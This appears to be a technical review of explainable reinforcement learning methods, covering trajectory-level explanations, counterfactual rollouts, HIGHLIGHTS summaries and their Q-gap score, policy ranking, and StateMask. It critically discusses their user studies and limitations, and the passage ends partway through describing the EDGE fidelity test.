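# Trajectory-level explanations of reinforcement learning agents and counterfactual rollout tests

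## Explaining one action and explaining a whole trajectory

Explainable reinforcement learning studies why agents that learn by trial and error behave as they do. Most of its methods explain either one action or the agent's behaviour in general. Trajectory-level methods fall between the two and explain the sequence of states and actions in one run, or in part of a run. They usually try to find the moments that mattered and explain why the agent took that path rather than another. Some include a test called a counterfactual rollout, in which a researcher returns the agent to some point on its path, forces it to act differently there, then lets it continue and checks whether the outcome is worse.

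### States, actions and values

At each step of reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number scoring what just happened. For a self-driving car crossing a city, the state is its position, its speed and the traffic around it, and the actions are steering, braking and accelerating. The reward might be −1 for every minute on the road, with a large penalty for a collision. A real car observes only part of the traffic. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this general case, where the agent must build an internal state from partial observations, from the simpler Markov decision process, where the observation reveals the full state. The standard definitions apply to the simpler case.

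A policy π is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. It may be deterministic or assign probabilities to several actions. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, treats "trajectory", "episode" and "rollout" as synonyms, but it helps to keep "rollout" for a run simulated on purpose from a chosen state. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

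Explanations lean on three expected values. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose the car reaches a junction. From there, the main road takes 20 minutes on average and the side streets take 26. With a reward of −1 per minute and no discounting, Q is −20 for the main road and −26 for the side streets. If the policy takes the main road three times out of four, then V = 0.75 × (−20) + 0.25 × (−26) = −21.5. The advantage is 1.5 for the main road and −4.5 for the side streets.

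A Q-value depends on how the agent itself will act later. If the car drives badly in narrow streets, side streets will get low Q-values even where a better driver would arrive sooner by taking them. OpenAI distinguishes this on-policy value from the optimal one, Q*, which assumes the best possible behaviour after the first action. Explanation methods often have to use the trained agent's own estimates, which Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, warn can be inexact and hard to compare between agents.

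### "Why did it brake here?" and "why did it take this route?"

*Know your Trajectory* (F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) holds that knowing why a car chose one route over another is more informative than knowing why it braked at a single intersection. This is doubtful as a general claim, because after an accident the single action is often what people need to understand. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) uses sudden braking as its example of a decision that needs explaining, because it matters whether an animal ran into the road or a sensor failed. *STACHE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining single actions, starts from the example of a taxi agent that generally performs well but then turns into a wall.

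Gajcin and Dusparic offer a more useful rule: the right level of explanation depends on the task and on who is asking. A passenger in the car may well ask about the route but is unlikely to ask why the steering angle changed slightly. Developers and experts have more use for the low-level explanation.

Many methods give that low-level answer. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected the agent's choice. It can be made by blurring a small patch, measuring how much the policy's output changes, and repeating this across the image. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, Greydanus and colleagues used such maps in Atari games and found that a Breakout agent attended to the top of the brick wall while it was still digging a tunnel towards it, and that a weak Ms Pac-Man agent did not attend to the ghosts. The maps also revealed that another agent, which played well, relied on hint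 pixels showing an expert's likely move.

Reward decomposition splits the reward into parts that people can understand and learns a Q-value for each part c, so that Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a). For the car, the parts might be time, fuel and safety. The explanation for braking is then that it loses a little on time but gains a lot on safety.

A third approach looks for a state close to the real one in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, the car would have kept going if the pedestrian had been further from the kerb. The quality of these generated states varies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reproduces a comparison from Ms Pac-Man in which the agent moved right and two image generators each produced a state where it would have moved left. The earlier method's image left out Ms Pac-Man, while the later method's image showed her in a safe part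 of the maze.

All of these give little account of time. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the gap with a small grid in which an agent must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. The agent steps right because it picked up the blue key some moves ago and must now go to the blue lock. A saliency map could highlight the key, since having it is part of the current state, but the map would leave out the earlier choice of blue over another colour and the steps still to come.

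Reward decomposition accounts for delayed consequences better, since each Q_c is a sum of expected future rewards. But it gives only their total, so the reader learns how much braking is worth in safety without learning when the danger would have arrived or which later actions that value depends on.

The effect of one choice can also depend on later ones. Leaving the main road might add six minutes to the car's trip if the car rejoins the road at the next junction, but save ten if it also takes the bridge. A Q-value measures the expected return from a single departure, after which the agent resumes its policy. If the policy never takes the bridge, the turn gets a low score, and an explanation of that turn alone won't reveal the better pair of choices.

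### Three meanings of "trajectory-level"

Researchers use trajectories in explanations for at least three different purposes, and the results are not interchangeable.

Selecting short clips is the oldest of the three approaches in this literature. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, finds the states where the best and worst actions differ most in Q-value, adds the states just before and after, and shows the clips to a person. The viewer learns how the agent acts when its choice of action matters a lot. The clips explain the policy in general and leave out most of any given run.

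F and colleagues rank complete runs by scoring every state-action pair in a run and averaging the scores. They object that HIGHLIGHTS summarises behaviour through separate states and does not analyse the full sequence. They instead study one path from beginning to end and compare it with alternatives.

Other work explains a decision, which can be a single action, by identifying the trajectories in the training data that led to it. Rajapakse and colleagues describe a technique in which researchers train further policies with certain trajectories removed from the data and attribute any change in behaviour to the missing ones. They extend it to agents with several objectives, such as a simulated running robot that can take long leaps for speed or short strides to save energy.

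For the car, these would produce a video of it handling a dangerous junction, a high rank for one trip, and a set of training drives from which it learned to avoid the ring road. None of the three directly explains why the car took this route today, though the ranked trip comes closest once there are other trips to compare it with.

A survey by Saulières, first posted in 2025, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain. It counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain an action and only 13 that explain a sequence, with some works counted in more than one category. Of the 13, six compare the agent's sequence with a counterfactual one, four pick out the most important steps, states or actions, and three make the description of the environment readable. Saulières suspects that the imbalance comes from research on classifiers, where methods explain either one decision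 or the whole model.

The count of six depends partly on how the survey classifies papers. It puts HIGHLIGHTS under policy summaries, along with a dozen other works that summarise a policy through sequences. A 2024 method by Amitai, Septon and Amir shows the user what would have happened if the agent had taken another action, but the survey classifies it as action-level because the sequence explains a single choice. The survey also includes papers only up to 2024, before F and colleagues published. Six is therefore better read as a lower bound on the number of works that compare an actual sequence with an alternative. Testing is limited across the field. Of the 238 papers that fall squarely within it, 55 compared their explanations with those of another method, and 55 ran a user study.

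### Contrastive questions and counterfactual rollouts

People who ask why a car took a route usually have another route in mind. They are asking a contrastive question, "Why this, and not that?" *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), a paper on robots with tree-shaped control programs, defines this kind of question in terms of a fact A, which happened, and a foil B, which did not. A and B concern the same variable or set of variables and cannot both be true. A complete answer gives reasons for A and pairs each reason with a change that would have led to B.

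The explanation of a choice depends on the foil, which is the alternative it is compared with. A driver might choose the main road over the side streets to save time, and choose it over the bridge to avoid a toll. An explanation that doesn't name its foil can easily answer a different question from the one the reader asked.

Methods also differ in what they change. The altered-state methods keep the agent as it is and change the situation. *ACTER* (2024) objects that such explanations show what the state should have been but not which actions would have produced it. Its algorithm searches the agent's past for different actions that would have prevented a failure. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) had already posed the stricter problem of finding a sequence that differs from the observed one in at most k actions and would have led to a better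 outcome. It uses a causal model of the environment's randomness to work out what would have happened in the same run, with the same random events. Because k can be larger than one, such a search could find the turn and the bridge together.

Those methods look for something better than what the agent did, whereas a counterfactual rollout more often checks that the neighbouring options are worse. In the version of F and colleagues, the procedure visits each state sᵢ on the original path, forces an action other than the original aᵢ, and then lets the policy π take over. It compares the total reward, length and importance score of each new run with those of the original. If every alternative is longer or earns less, the difference explains why the agent did not take it.

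Other researchers choose the foil differently. In 2018, Van der Waa and colleagues ran two policies from the same state for a fixed number of steps and reported the outcomes that only one policy reached. Alabdulkarim and Riedl let the user propose one or more actions before the agent's policy resumes. The term "counterfactual trajectory" also varies in meaning. Frost and colleagues use it for a method that, according to *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), guides the agent to diverse, unseen states so that users can watch what it does there. The aim is to show behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, which doesn't require a comparison with a path the agent took.

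Q(s,a′) is by definition the expected return from taking action a′ in state s and then following the policy. Averaging the returns of many rollouts that force a′ in s therefore measures it without relying on the agent's own estimate, which is the test's main advantage. If the environment has any randomness, a single rollout is only one sample from a distribution of returns. Even a reliable average shows only how much deviating changes the return under this policy, not why the agent chose its original action.

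The test also needs a list of alternative actions. This is easy to produce for an agent with four possible moves on a grid, but harder for one that controls a brake pedal, where "a different action" could mean pressing one per cent harder. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* handles this by defining a distance between action sequences and using optimisation to find counterfactual actions that stay as close as possible to the observed ones.

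### How far counterfactual methods have got

Most of the evidence comes from simplified environments. In August 2026, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic wrote in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* that researchers had so far applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only in such environments, including Gridworld and Atari games. That seems about right for methods that alter the state, but it is a little too strong as a general claim, since the 2021 work on sequences with at most k changes used real data from cognitive behavioural therapy.

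The researchers' own test bed is a simulation modelled on New York's bike-share system, with five stations and a state of 38 features. The agent chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many to move, up to ten. It loses 100 points for each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike it moves. The researchers ran four methods on 100 states, chosen from 306 that came up while the agent ran. They chose states with a large difference between the best and worst action, a criterion they took from HIGHLIGHTS.

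Each method produced an explanation in 99% of cases, but their computing times differed widely. GANterfactual-RL, which trains a neural network to generate altered states, needed more than half a day of training and then took under a millisecond per explanation. Only 82% of the states it generated were plausible, for instance in having no station with more bikes than it had room for. The other three methods, all variants of RACCER, search through states that the agent can reach. All the states they produced were plausible, and they needed no training in advance, but they took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation on average, which is slow for a passenger who wants to know why the car has just turned off the main road.

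The simulation of five bicycle stations is closer to real use than Atari games but still far from a city-scale network. Gajcin and colleagues ran no user study, and they acknowledge that their metrics do not measure how useful the explanations are to people. All four methods return an altered state in which the agent would have chosen differently, but the evaluation does not compare the rewards of the two courses of action. The team had to add a function that resets the simulator to any intermediate state, so that the agent could try different actions from the same point. Counterfactual rollouts need the same function, which a real bicycle network does not have.

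## HIGHLIGHTS and the gap between the best and worst action

Gajcin and colleagues chose their bicycle-sharing states by a score called the Q-gap, which is the highest Q-value in a state minus the lowest:

I(s) = ΔQ(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

At the junction where the main road had a Q-value of −20 and the side streets −26, the gap is 6. If both routes took equally long, the gap would be zero and the choice wouldn't matter. The formula leaves out the action the agent took, so a state gets the same score whether the agent picked the best option or the worst. The Q-gap therefore cannot explain a choice by itself. It only indicates where the choice mattered a lot, and only to the extent that the Q-values are accurate.

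### A measure from teaching

The Q-gap comes from research on when a learning agent needs help. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) credits it to Clouse, who used it in 1996 to approximate a learner's confidence in a state. Torrey and Taylor had a trained agent teach a new one by recommending actions a limited number of times. The teacher calculated the gap from its own Q-values and gave advice only where the gap passed a threshold.

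In Pac-Man the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Saving the advice for states with a large gap generally helped more than using it all at the start, but the advantage was small, and for some pairs of teacher and student it was not statistically significant. A large gap meant that a mistake would do a lot of harm, but not that the student was likely to make one. The students learned even faster when they announced their next move and the teacher corrected only mistakes in important states.

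Comparing with the worst action makes sense for a teacher, since a beginner may well take it, but it is less obviously right for a trained agent. The measure reached explanation research partly through Ofra Amir. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, published two years before HIGHLIGHTS, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied how to time advice from a human teacher who cannot watch the student constantly.

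### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to show people what an agent can do without making them watch hours of uneventful behaviour. In their experiments, the algorithm ran 50 simulations of the agent and kept five clips of 40 states each. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes a step, and the algorithm adds the state and action to a buffer that holds the last 40.
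2. The algorithm computes the state's Q-gap from the agent's own Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state gets a place. If it is full, the state must have a larger gap than the lowest-scoring one in the summary, which it then replaces.
4. Ten steps later, the algorithm saves the buffer as a clip. The clip therefore contains 29 states before the important one, the state itself and ten states after it.
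5. Once a state has a place, the algorithm lets 50 states go by before it considers another, so that clips don't overlap.

The waiting period can make HIGHLIGHTS miss important states. If a state with a gap of 150 enters the summary and one with a gap of 300 comes up 20 steps later, the algorithm skips the more important state, and the clip of the first one ends too early to include it. A similar state will probably turn up again over 50 games, but the summary could miss a rare event. Amir and Amir pick states during the simulation to save time and memory, and they note that the algorithm could easily work on stored runs instead.

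The five clips can also be nearly identical. To avoid this, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, rather than with the lowest-scoring one. For example, a full summary might contain a narrow escape from a ghost, with a gap of 400, and a chance to eat a power pellet, with a gap of 150. If the agent then has another narrow escape, with a gap of 300, the original algorithm would replace the power pellet with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two escapes, keeps the first and leaves the power pellet in place. The variant needs a measure of distance between states, such as the Euclidean distance between their feature vectors.

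### The Ms. Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested both versions on Ms. Pac-Man, in a maze where the agent has at most four moves to choose from at a time. It earns points by eating pellets, and a power pellet lets it eat the ghosts for a short time. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, and these agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk watched summaries of two agents with the score hidden and chose which one they would like to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

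In the first experiment, 40 people compared every pair of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, the first five clips of play, and five random clips. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. On Amir and Amir's scale, the advantage over random clips is small, and it was significant only when people compared the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents.

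The first clips were an easy baseline to beat because they could mislead people. The 200-episode and 2,000-episode agents should have been the easiest to compare, but many people thought the better agent was playing riskily. Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game.

The second experiment, with 48 new participants, replaced the first clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Compared with random clips, the odds of a correct choice were about three times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and five times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The two algorithms differed significantly only for the hardest pair, the 200-episode and 400-episode agents, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS.

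For that pair, people often explained their choice by pointing to a clip of a ghost catching the weaker agent. Participants apparently all watched the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of each agent, so the result may depend heavily on that one clip. A test with 48 viewers can show that people read that video correctly, but not that the algorithm would produce an equally useful one on another run. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries show how likely each situation is, so that viewers don't give single events too much weight.

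Participants were poor judges of how well they were doing. In the one comparison in the first experiment where HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips, it did not make them more confident. They also tended to rate HIGHLIGHTS as more helpful than the other summaries, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. Amir and Amir suggest that this may be because weaker agents have fewer skills to show, or because their Q-values are less accurate, so the algorithm may pick the wrong states. If the second explanation is right, the method is least reliable for weaker agents, which most need checking.

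### What one disastrous action does to the score

Amir and Amir warn that the Q-gap may not make sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent will never consider the worst one. Suppose an agent has two actions with Q-values of 10 and 9. The gap is 1, so the choice hardly matters. If a third action worth −50 becomes available, the gap jumps to 60, although the agent is still choosing between 10 and 9. An agent driving on a motorway always has an action like this, since it could steer into the barrier at any moment, so its Q-gap could be large even during an uneventful hour.

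Other measures react differently. The entropy values in the table are for a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q. Low entropy means that the policy strongly favours a few actions and counts as high importance, whereas higher values of the other measures indicate higher importance.

| Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best | Best minus mean | Variance | Policy entropy |
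|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 10, 9, −50 | 60 | 1 | 20.3 | 787 | 0.58 |
| 10, 10, −50 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 800 | 0.69 |
| 10, −50, −50 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 800 | 0.00 |

The three differences compare the best action with different foils: the worst action, the next-best action, and an action picked at random. The next-best action is usually closest to what people have in mind when they ask why the agent did one thing rather than another. Adding the −50 action leaves the score for that comparison at 1.

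But the gap between the best and second-best actions misses some dangerous states. If a car can avoid a pedestrian equally well by braking or changing lanes, the gap is zero, even though carrying on would be a disaster. Amir and Amir name variance and regret as possible replacements. Variance does reflect the danger, but it is 800 whether one of the three actions is disastrous or two are.

The right measure depends on the question. Someone supervising an unreliable driver should care about the gap of 60 between the best and worst actions, because the driver might take the worst one. Someone who wants to know why a competent agent preferred an action worth 10 to one worth 9 should look at the gap of 1. All the value-based measures also assume that the agent's Q-values are accurate, and checking whether a large gap means a real loss takes repeated rollouts.

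### Best minus second-best in Atari

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to neural-network agents playing the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. They replaced the gap between the best and worst Q-values with the gap between the best and second-best, because the lowest Q-value in a state could be almost arbitrary. This version has nine actions, some of which overlap ("left" and "up-left" often have the same effect). Two of the three agents clearly avoided certain actions, and an agent that rarely tries an action learns little about its value.

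Overlapping actions could also be a problem for the new measure. If "left" and "up-left" both lead to safety, and the agent has learned this, their Q-values should be nearly equal. The score would then be close to zero no matter how bad the other seven actions were.

Huber and colleagues ran a user study with three agents that had different goals. One learned from the normal game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pellets, and one lost extra points whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants were divided into four groups, who saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or random ones, with or without saliency maps. Each summary had five clips, each showing a chosen state and the ten states before and after it. The random clips mostly showed situations the agent often met.

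Participants again chose the better agent, this time in three pairs. Without saliency maps, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries got an average of 2.1 of the three right, against 1.63 for those who saw random clips. Guessing would give 1.5, which is within the confidence interval for random clips (1.34 to 1.91), so it is not clear that random clips helped. With saliency maps, participants were right 71% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 65% with random clips, but the difference was not significant.

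Another task asked people to name up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group scored 2.5 points without saliency maps and 2.55 with them, while the groups shown random states scored 1.5 and 0.73, respectively. Choosing the right states mattered more than adding saliency maps to mark what the agent attended to. The maps brought no significant improvement in either task, though they may have helped people describe the strategies in their own words.

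This supports choosing clips carefully, but it is not evidence for the original Q-gap, which Huber and colleagues had replaced. It also does not separate the effect of the importance score from that of picking varied clips. The tasks measured what people understood about an agent's general strategy and skill, and did not ask them to explain any particular move.

### Random actions and policy entropy

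Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide whether to use a robot and when to take over from it. They gave two definitions of a critical state. One uses best minus mean, which is the expected loss from taking one action at random instead of the best one. The other uses the entropy of the policy:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

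Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action, and highest when it picks all actions equally often. An advantage of using entropy is that it doesn't require Q-values. But it can help identify important states only if the agent acts randomly in unimportant ones. Ordinary training may produce a policy that nearly always picks the same action in a given state, which makes every state look critical.

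Huang and colleagues therefore used soft actor-critic, a training method that rewards an agent for acting randomly as well as for doing its task. Even then, they found Q-values more reliable than the policy's entropy, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy without behaving differently. For instance, if a simulator caps steering commands, the policy can vary its commands above the cap without affecting the car.

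Huang and colleagues' first experiment used the game Pong and 72 participants. They put together sets of critical states with at most one error per set, rather than taking the states from a trained agent. People trusted the agent significantly less after seeing it take a wrong action in a critical state, but leaving out a state that should have been critical did not significantly lower their trust. This is a serious weakness of critical-state summaries, because a dangerous state that the agent doesn't identify as critical will be missing from its summary, and viewers have to notice the omission themselves.

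The main experiment compared two driving policies. One crashed about once every 700 steps and the other about once every 640. For each policy, Huang and colleagues took the most critical 10% of 10,000 steps, sorted them into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. They computed criticality from Q-values, after dividing the continuous steering range into 200 actions.

Of the 60 participants, those who saw the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. People who watched a minute of driving or saw random states did not make this distinction. The critical-states group also tended to give the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant.

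Entropy has since been used to help choose where a counterfactual trajectory should start. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) compare part of a run with an alternative that begins in the same state. Their six criteria for a good comparison include low policy entropy in that state, similarity to the original and short length. Low entropy means the agent strongly preferred some actions over others, but that preference may be a harmless habit.

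### Later work and written summaries

The studies from 2018 to 2020 were early tests in simple games and a driving simulator. *I Don't Think So* (2021) compared two agents by showing the states where they would act differently, as Amir and Amir had suggested. Participants struggled to identify the better agent from HIGHLIGHTS summaries and did better when they saw these disagreements. One HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show its agent only in the bottom lane, which again suggests that a lot can depend on a single video.

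A Bayesian method in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) treats the choice of examples as an inference problem, selecting states and actions to give the user an overall understanding of the policy. V-Goal, also from 2025, keeps the Q-gap but weights it by the state's value relative to the goal's value.

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) challenged video clips most directly in *SySLLM*. Their method turns an agent's observations and actions into text and has a large language model summarise the agent's behaviour. They compared it with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door in a grid world. One agent could see well ahead, one saw only a three-by-three area, and one moved at random. The video summaries had 20 highlights chosen from 300 episodes, many more than the five clips used in 2018.

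Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summary. When participants matched a summary to one of three short videos of agents, the written and video groups did about equally well for each agent. The differences were not significant, and the odds ratios did not consistently favor either group. Readers of the written summary were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent, but not significantly more accurate.

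*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study, also compared the generated summaries with those of human experts. On average, the generated summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts supported 84% of the points in the generated summaries, with partial matches counting as half. All the experts rejected the statement that one agent frequently checked for walls in its path. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long surpassed, so accuracy may well be better today.

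Some participants liked the text because it explained an agent's strange turn, which they could not work out from the video. But the language model received only a description of the task and a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. It had no access to the agent's Q-values and did not test alternative actions, so its explanations were guesses from behaviour, much like those of a person watching the clips.

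## Policy ranking and StateMask, which override the agent to find important states

The Q-gap is only as reliable as the agent's Q-value estimates. Another way to find important states is to override some of the agent's actions and check whether the outcome changes. This requires a simulator, many runs and a decision about what the agent should do instead, but not Q-values or access to the policy's internals.

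### A method for finding bugs

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, adapted a software-testing technique called spectrum-based fault localisation. A programmer runs a program on many tests, records which lines of code each test executes, and ranks the lines by how closely their execution correlates with failure. The adapted version examines states in which the agent's action was replaced, instead of lines of code.

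The replacement is a default action chosen by the user, such as "repeat the previous action". Whenever the agent reaches a new state, the method switches to the default with a fixed probability (20% in most of the experiments) and makes the same choice if the agent returns to that state in the same run. Each run counts as a success or a failure, for instance by whether the score passed a threshold. Pouget and colleagues set the threshold to get enough runs of each kind.

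Suppose a car's default is to keep its previous speed and steering, and a run succeeds if the car arrives without a scratch. Six runs might go like this:

| Run | Bend | Straight stretch | Crossing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | policy | default | policy | success |
| 2 | default | policy | policy | failure |
| 3 | default | default | policy | failure |
| 4 | policy | default | default | success |
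| 5 | policy | policy | default | failure |
| 6 | policy | default | policy | success |

Pouget and colleagues used four scoring formulas. One of them, Ochiai, works out as:

score(s) = F_d / √((F_d + F_π)(F_d + P_d))

F_d is the number of failed runs that used the default in state s, F_π the number of failed runs that followed the policy there, and P_d the number of successful runs that used the default there. The bend scores 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82, the crossing 1/√(3 × 2) = 0.41, and the straight stretch 1/√(3 × 4) = 0.29. (The definitions printed in the paper count the agent's own action where this version counts the default. Taken literally, they would reverse the ranking that Pouget and colleagues describe.)

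The straight stretch scores as high as 0.29 only because of run 3, in which the car also failed to steer at the bend. More runs reduce the effect of such coincidences. Pouget and colleagues used 5,000 runs for each of their two simpler environments and 1,000 for each Atari game. They also grouped similar states, for example by shrinking Atari screens to 18 by 14 pixels, because otherwise few states would come up often enough to score.

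### Pruned policies

Nobody knows the true ranking of states in a complex game, so Pouget and colleagues checked their ranking indirectly. They built pruned policies, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. If the ranking is good, a pruned policy should perform well while keeping only a small share of the original policy's decisions.

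The tests covered MiniGrid (where the agent must find the gap in a wall), CartPole (where it balances a pole on a cart) and 23 Atari games. For some of these environments, the table shows how much of the original policy the pruned policy had to keep to recover 90% of the original performance.

| Environment | States kept, fault localisation | States kept, random ranking | Steps using the policy, fault localisation | Steps using the policy, random ranking |
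|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The ranking is clearly better than chance at picking states, but the pruned policies are often less simple than they seem. In StarGunner, the default replaced the original policy in 60% of states, yet the agent still followed the original policy in 99% of steps because it kept that policy in the states it visited most. In six of the 23 Atari games, the pruned policies never recovered 90% of the original performance. In 13 of the other 17, the pruned policy needed the original decisions in more than 80% of steps to reach that 90% level. Only in Breakout could the default replace the policy in 90% of states at that level, although Pouget and colleagues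 write that this is often possible. The figures use the best of the four formulas at each point, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

Some of the failures come from the test rather than the ranking. A pruned policy takes the default action in any state that never came up during the ranking. In Boxing, 75% of the states the pruned policy visited were of this kind, and it recovered only 30% of the original performance.

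The score also depends on the default. When Pouget and colleagues replaced "repeat the previous action" with a random action, the results changed little in most games, and they concluded that the choice did not affect their findings. But the share of steps that needed the original policy rose from 42% to 96% in Pong and fell from 97% to 71% in Phoenix. Three games that had recovered 90% of their performance no longer did.

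This makes sense if we treat the default as the foil in a contrastive question. A high score at the crossing explains why the car slowed down rather than kept going, but it may not explain why the car slowed down rather than turned off. In CartPole, if the default were always to push right, states where the pole leans left would matter more than their mirror images.

A weak agent can still choose well in important states. In CartPole, a good policy and a poor one chose the same action 80% of the time in the tenth of states ranked most important, compared with about 64% overall. The poor policy seems to have learned the most important decisions first.

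### The causal version and backup actions

McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replaced the fault-localisation formulas with an estimate of how much one action adds to the return:

C(s,a) = V_{π,a}(s₀) − E_{a′}[V_{π,a′}(s₀)]

Both terms are expected returns from the start of the run, s₀, when the agent follows its policy at every step but one. At that step, it takes its actual action a in the first term and a random action a′ in the second. The score measures how much return the agent loses by taking the random action, not how often a replacement coincides with failure. It also would not attribute the missed bend to the straight stretch, since the two cases it compares differ in only one action.

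In 20 MiniGrid environments with lava to avoid, policies pruned using the causal score recovered the original reward about as well as those pruned using fault localisation. McNamee and Chockler prefer the causal score because it is more direct and easier to interpret. They leave combinations of decisions to future work.

That omission matters when the agent has a backup. Suppose a car can avoid a pedestrian by braking at either of two moments, and normally brakes at the first. Overriding only the first action makes the policy brake at the second moment, so the first action's causal score is zero. Overriding only the second doesn't change the outcome because the car has already slowed down, so its score is zero too. Both actions score zero even though the car hits the pedestrian if it brakes at neither moment.

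Fault localisation can detect this because it replaces several actions in the same run. With a replacement rate of 20%, the car misses both chances to brake in 4% of runs. If nothing else causes failures, the first braking moment gets an Ochiai score of about 0.45, while a state with no effect gets about 0.09. The causal version removes some misleading coincidences but also loses this information.

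Pouget and colleagues found a related problem in their pruned policies. Restoring the original action in one more state sometimes made performance worse, because the agent then reached states where it still took the default action. Their graphs don't show these drops because they plot the best result achieved with a given share of states or fewer.

### How StateMask finds steps that don't matter

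Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, use a second neural network to learn where random actions do no harm. The original agent stays fixed. At each step, the mask network observes the state and outputs a 0 or a 1:

- If the output is 0, the agent takes the action aₜ that its policy chose.
- If the output is 1, it takes a random action other than aₜ.

The network is trained to minimise |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|, where η is the expected total reward. It could do this perfectly by never masking, so the full method adds a term that encourages masking. If the network masks as many steps as it can without changing the reward, the steps it leaves unmasked should be those where a random action would change the reward. A state's importance is therefore the probability that the network does not mask it. In Pong, the network masks steps where the ball is moving away from the agent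 and leaves unmasked those where the ball is about to arrive.

The mask network learns by reinforcement learning. If the masked agent earns a reward of 80 and the original earns 100, the next update should bring the masked agent to between 80 and 120, no further from 100 than before. In theory, this makes the difference shrink steadily without swinging back and forth.

StateMask aims to preserve the agent's original reward, even when that reward is bad. Cheng and colleagues also tried a version that maximised the masked agent's reward. With weaker agents, this version tended to replace the mistakes that had lost the game with random moves, which might do better, and so marked those mistakes as unimportant. In the board game Breakthrough, its reward differed from a weak agent's by 29%, compared with 13% for StateMask.

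Across ten games, the masked agents' rewards differed from the originals' by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, in five of the games, Cheng and colleagues set the weight of the term that encourages masking to zero, and a network that masked nothing would have shown no difference in reward.

StateMask can also miss steps that matter only in combination. In the braking example, a well-trained network could mask the first chance to brake and then let the agent use the second. On the original run, where the car brakes at the first chance, both steps would look unimportant. True criticality, which randomises the agent's next n actions, could reveal the danger if n covers both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask can also miss good and bad moves that offset each other in the same run. If replacing one loses ten points and replacing the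 other gains ten, the network can mask both without changing the total.

### EDGE and the fidelity test

*EDGE*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, introduced the main test of these scores in 2021, along with its own method. The method trains a model to predict the final reward from recorded episodes, without overriding the agent. The model uses a recurrent neural network and a Gaussian process to capture similarities between steps and between episodes. Its last layer is a linear regression with a weight for each time step, and these weights serve as importance scores. They can show that a step helps predict the result, but not that a different action there would have changed it.

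The fidelity test does override the agent:

1. Rank the steps of a recorded run by importance and keep the top K%.
2. Find the longest unbroken sequence of steps among them, and call its length l.
3. Replay the run up to the start of that sequence.
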